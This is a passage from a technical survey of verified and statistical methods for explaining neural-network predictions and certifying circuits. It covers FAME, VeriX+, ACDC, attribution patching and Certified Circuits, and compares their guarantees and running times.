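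Fixing all the listed pixels still provably preserves the prediction, but the guarantee that the list is minimal is weaker. A counterexample for one pixel may also change some of the unknown pixels, which the final explanation holds fixed, so it doesn't prove that the pixel is needed. In the paper's introductory example, a network with nine inputs, the ordinary method proves that fixing inputs 6, 7 and 9 is enough. The new method also includes input 8, because it finds a counterexample for that input only by letting the undecided input 7 vary as well. The paper's formal definition requires that the verifier be unable to prove the prediction safe after freeing any one of the listed inputs, and the algorithm does not always meet that requirement.

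### Freeing many features with one bound

The system in *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of tests much further. It uses the straight-line bounds that a verifier computes before it splits any neurons. For each rival class, these bounds give an upper limit on how far the rival's score could rise relative to the predicted class's, and this limit is a sum with one term per feature. As in a linear classifier, each feature therefore has a "drop", and a set of features can safely vary as long as their total drop stays within a budget.

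The difference is that there is one budget for each rival class. Suppose the budgets for two rivals are 10 and 20, and three features have these costs:

| Feature | Cost against rival 1 (budget 10) | Cost against rival 2 (budget 20) | Largest share of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| b | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| c | 3 | 3 | 30% |

FAME frees the feature with the smallest share first, so it starts with c and then frees a. The totals are now 5 and 11. Freeing b would bring the first total to 12, which is over budget, so b stays fixed. FAME settled all three features with one calculation of the bounds, whereas a greedy pass would have made three queries. With only two classes there is a single budget, and this method frees as many features as the bounds allow. With more classes, finding the largest set is NP-hard, but in the experiments this method came within about nine features of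 the largest set and was roughly ten times as fast as an exact solver.

The bounds are too loose to be useful if every feature can vary at once. FAME therefore starts by assuming that at most m features vary, frees no more than m of them, and recomputes the bounds with those features free. It tries different values of m and repeats the process until it can free no more features. It then tests each remaining feature individually, still using only the bounds.

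Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+, an earlier system that combines binary search with an exact verifier. They also ran VeriX+ on what remained after FAME.

| Network | VeriX+: size, time | FAME: size, time | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280, 13.9 s | 225, 8.8 s | 224, 13.7 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160, 56.7 s | 122, 5.6 s | 114, 33.8 s |
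| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313, 56.2 s | 333, 5.3 s | 333, 9.3 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338, 185 s | 322, 7.4 s | 322, 138 s |

FAME's explanations are provably sufficient, but minimal only in the sense that the bounds it uses cannot free another feature. In three of the four rows they are still smaller than VeriX+'s subset-minimal explanations, which depend on the search order and are not the smallest possible. In the last row, the exact verifier ran for another 131 seconds and removed nothing, which showed that no single feature was superfluous. A user who only wanted a short, sufficient explanation could have stopped after seven seconds.

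### Language models

None of these systems has certified a circuit in a language model. Circuit searches in language models use ordinary forward passes as tests. Each test takes little compute, but a search needs many of them. ACDC runs one for each of GPT-2 Small's 32,000 edges. Makou and colleagues' experiments, which included 75 ACDC searches on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, took 736 GPU-hours, so a search took at most about ten on average.

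*Attribution patching* replaces the separate tests with an estimate. It runs the model once on the original prompt and once on a corrupted one, and then makes a single backward pass to compute gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each activation. The estimated effect of patching a component is

(corrupted value − original value) × gradient.

Attribution patching estimates the effect of every component in three passes, however many components there are. It assumes that the output changes linearly, which can fail badly near a ReLU's threshold. Take a neuron that computes relu(a + b − 1), with a and b both 0. Its gradient is zero, so attribution patching predicts that changing a and b to 1 will have no effect, but the neuron's output rises from 0 to 1. Researchers can run the finished circuit to see whether it works on their prompts. This check takes little compute, but it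 covers only those prompts and does not show which components were wrongly left out.

Attribution graphs take the approximation further. Researchers train a substitute to imitate parts of a model using more readable features, replace those parts with it, and then trace how strongly the features influence one another on a given prompt. Anthropic has used such graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model far beyond what current verifiers can handle. Because the graph describes the substitute, researchers have to intervene on the original model to test whether the graph describes that model too.

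### Statistical guarantees

*Certified Circuits* (2026) runs a discovery method on random subsamples of a dataset. Its guarantee is about how stable the circuit is when the data change, so it needs no verification queries. The total running time is that of one ordinary search multiplied by the number of subsamples.

Repeating the search on random subsamples can guarantee that a component still appears in most circuits after a small change to the dataset. In a simple version of the argument, each subsample includes each example with probability 10%, and someone replaces three examples in the dataset. A subsample misses all three with probability 0.9³, or about 73%, and the search then returns the same circuit as before. The replacements can therefore change the result in at most 27% of subsamples. A component that appears in more than 77% of the original circuits will still appear in more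 than half of the new ones, whatever the replacements are.

The argument makes no assumption about the network or the search method, so it applies to models that no verifier can handle, although a stable circuit can still be unfaithful. The 77% is estimated from a finite number of runs, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence. Several hundred runs might be feasible with attribution patching, but they would not be with ACDC, at ten GPU-hours each.

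### Comparing the figures

| Method | What it guarantees | Largest model with a reported time | Time for one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadad and colleagues | circuit faithful throughout a region | 72-filter image network | 50 minutes |
| Bassan and colleagues | sufficient and subset-minimal within a region | image network with 4 million weights | 20 minutes |
| De Palma and colleagues | sufficient within a region; minimality depends on the verifier | image network with 17 million parameters | 74 to 109 minutes |
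| ACDC | none | language model with 1.4 billion parameters | about 10 GPU-hours or less, averaged over five models |

The table omits FAME because its networks are hard to classify by size. Its running times of five to nine seconds are the shortest of any verified method here. The paper also applies FAME to a residual network for CIFAR-10, the type of network in which Hadad and colleagues certified circuits.

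The last column is a poor basis for ranking the methods. Bassan and colleagues report that their method explained a TaxiNet prediction in 36 seconds, while an earlier study needed 8,815 seconds, almost 250 times as long, for the same network design. But when they ran the old and new methods with the same verifier, the new one was never much more than twice as fast. Most of the difference therefore probably comes from different verifiers, machines and settings.

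The regions also differ in size. Bassan and colleagues let each CIFAR-10 value vary by only 0.001, a tenth of what they allowed for digits and traffic signs, because the network was not very robust. The smaller region partly explains why their largest network did not take the longest. De Palma and colleagues used much larger regions, but their 17-million-parameter network had been specially trained to make robustness easier to prove. An ordinary network of that size might be far harder to verify. Their times for this network are also averages over just three images.

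Nearly all these times are for a single answer. An exception is the earlier experiment in which Izza and Marques-Silva listed 100 contrastive reasons per image, and even that list was incomplete. For circuits, joint listing with blocking sets needs up to n + 1 faithfulness tests for each new entry. With 72 filters and 41 seconds per test, that is up to about 50 minutes per entry, so a list of a thousand could take five weeks, assuming that the test is monotone and always takes the same time. For the 32,000 edges of GPT-2 Small, one greedy pass at 41 seconds per test would take 15 days. That number of tests is manageable, but no existing verifier could run even one of them on GPT-2 Small in close to 41 seconds.
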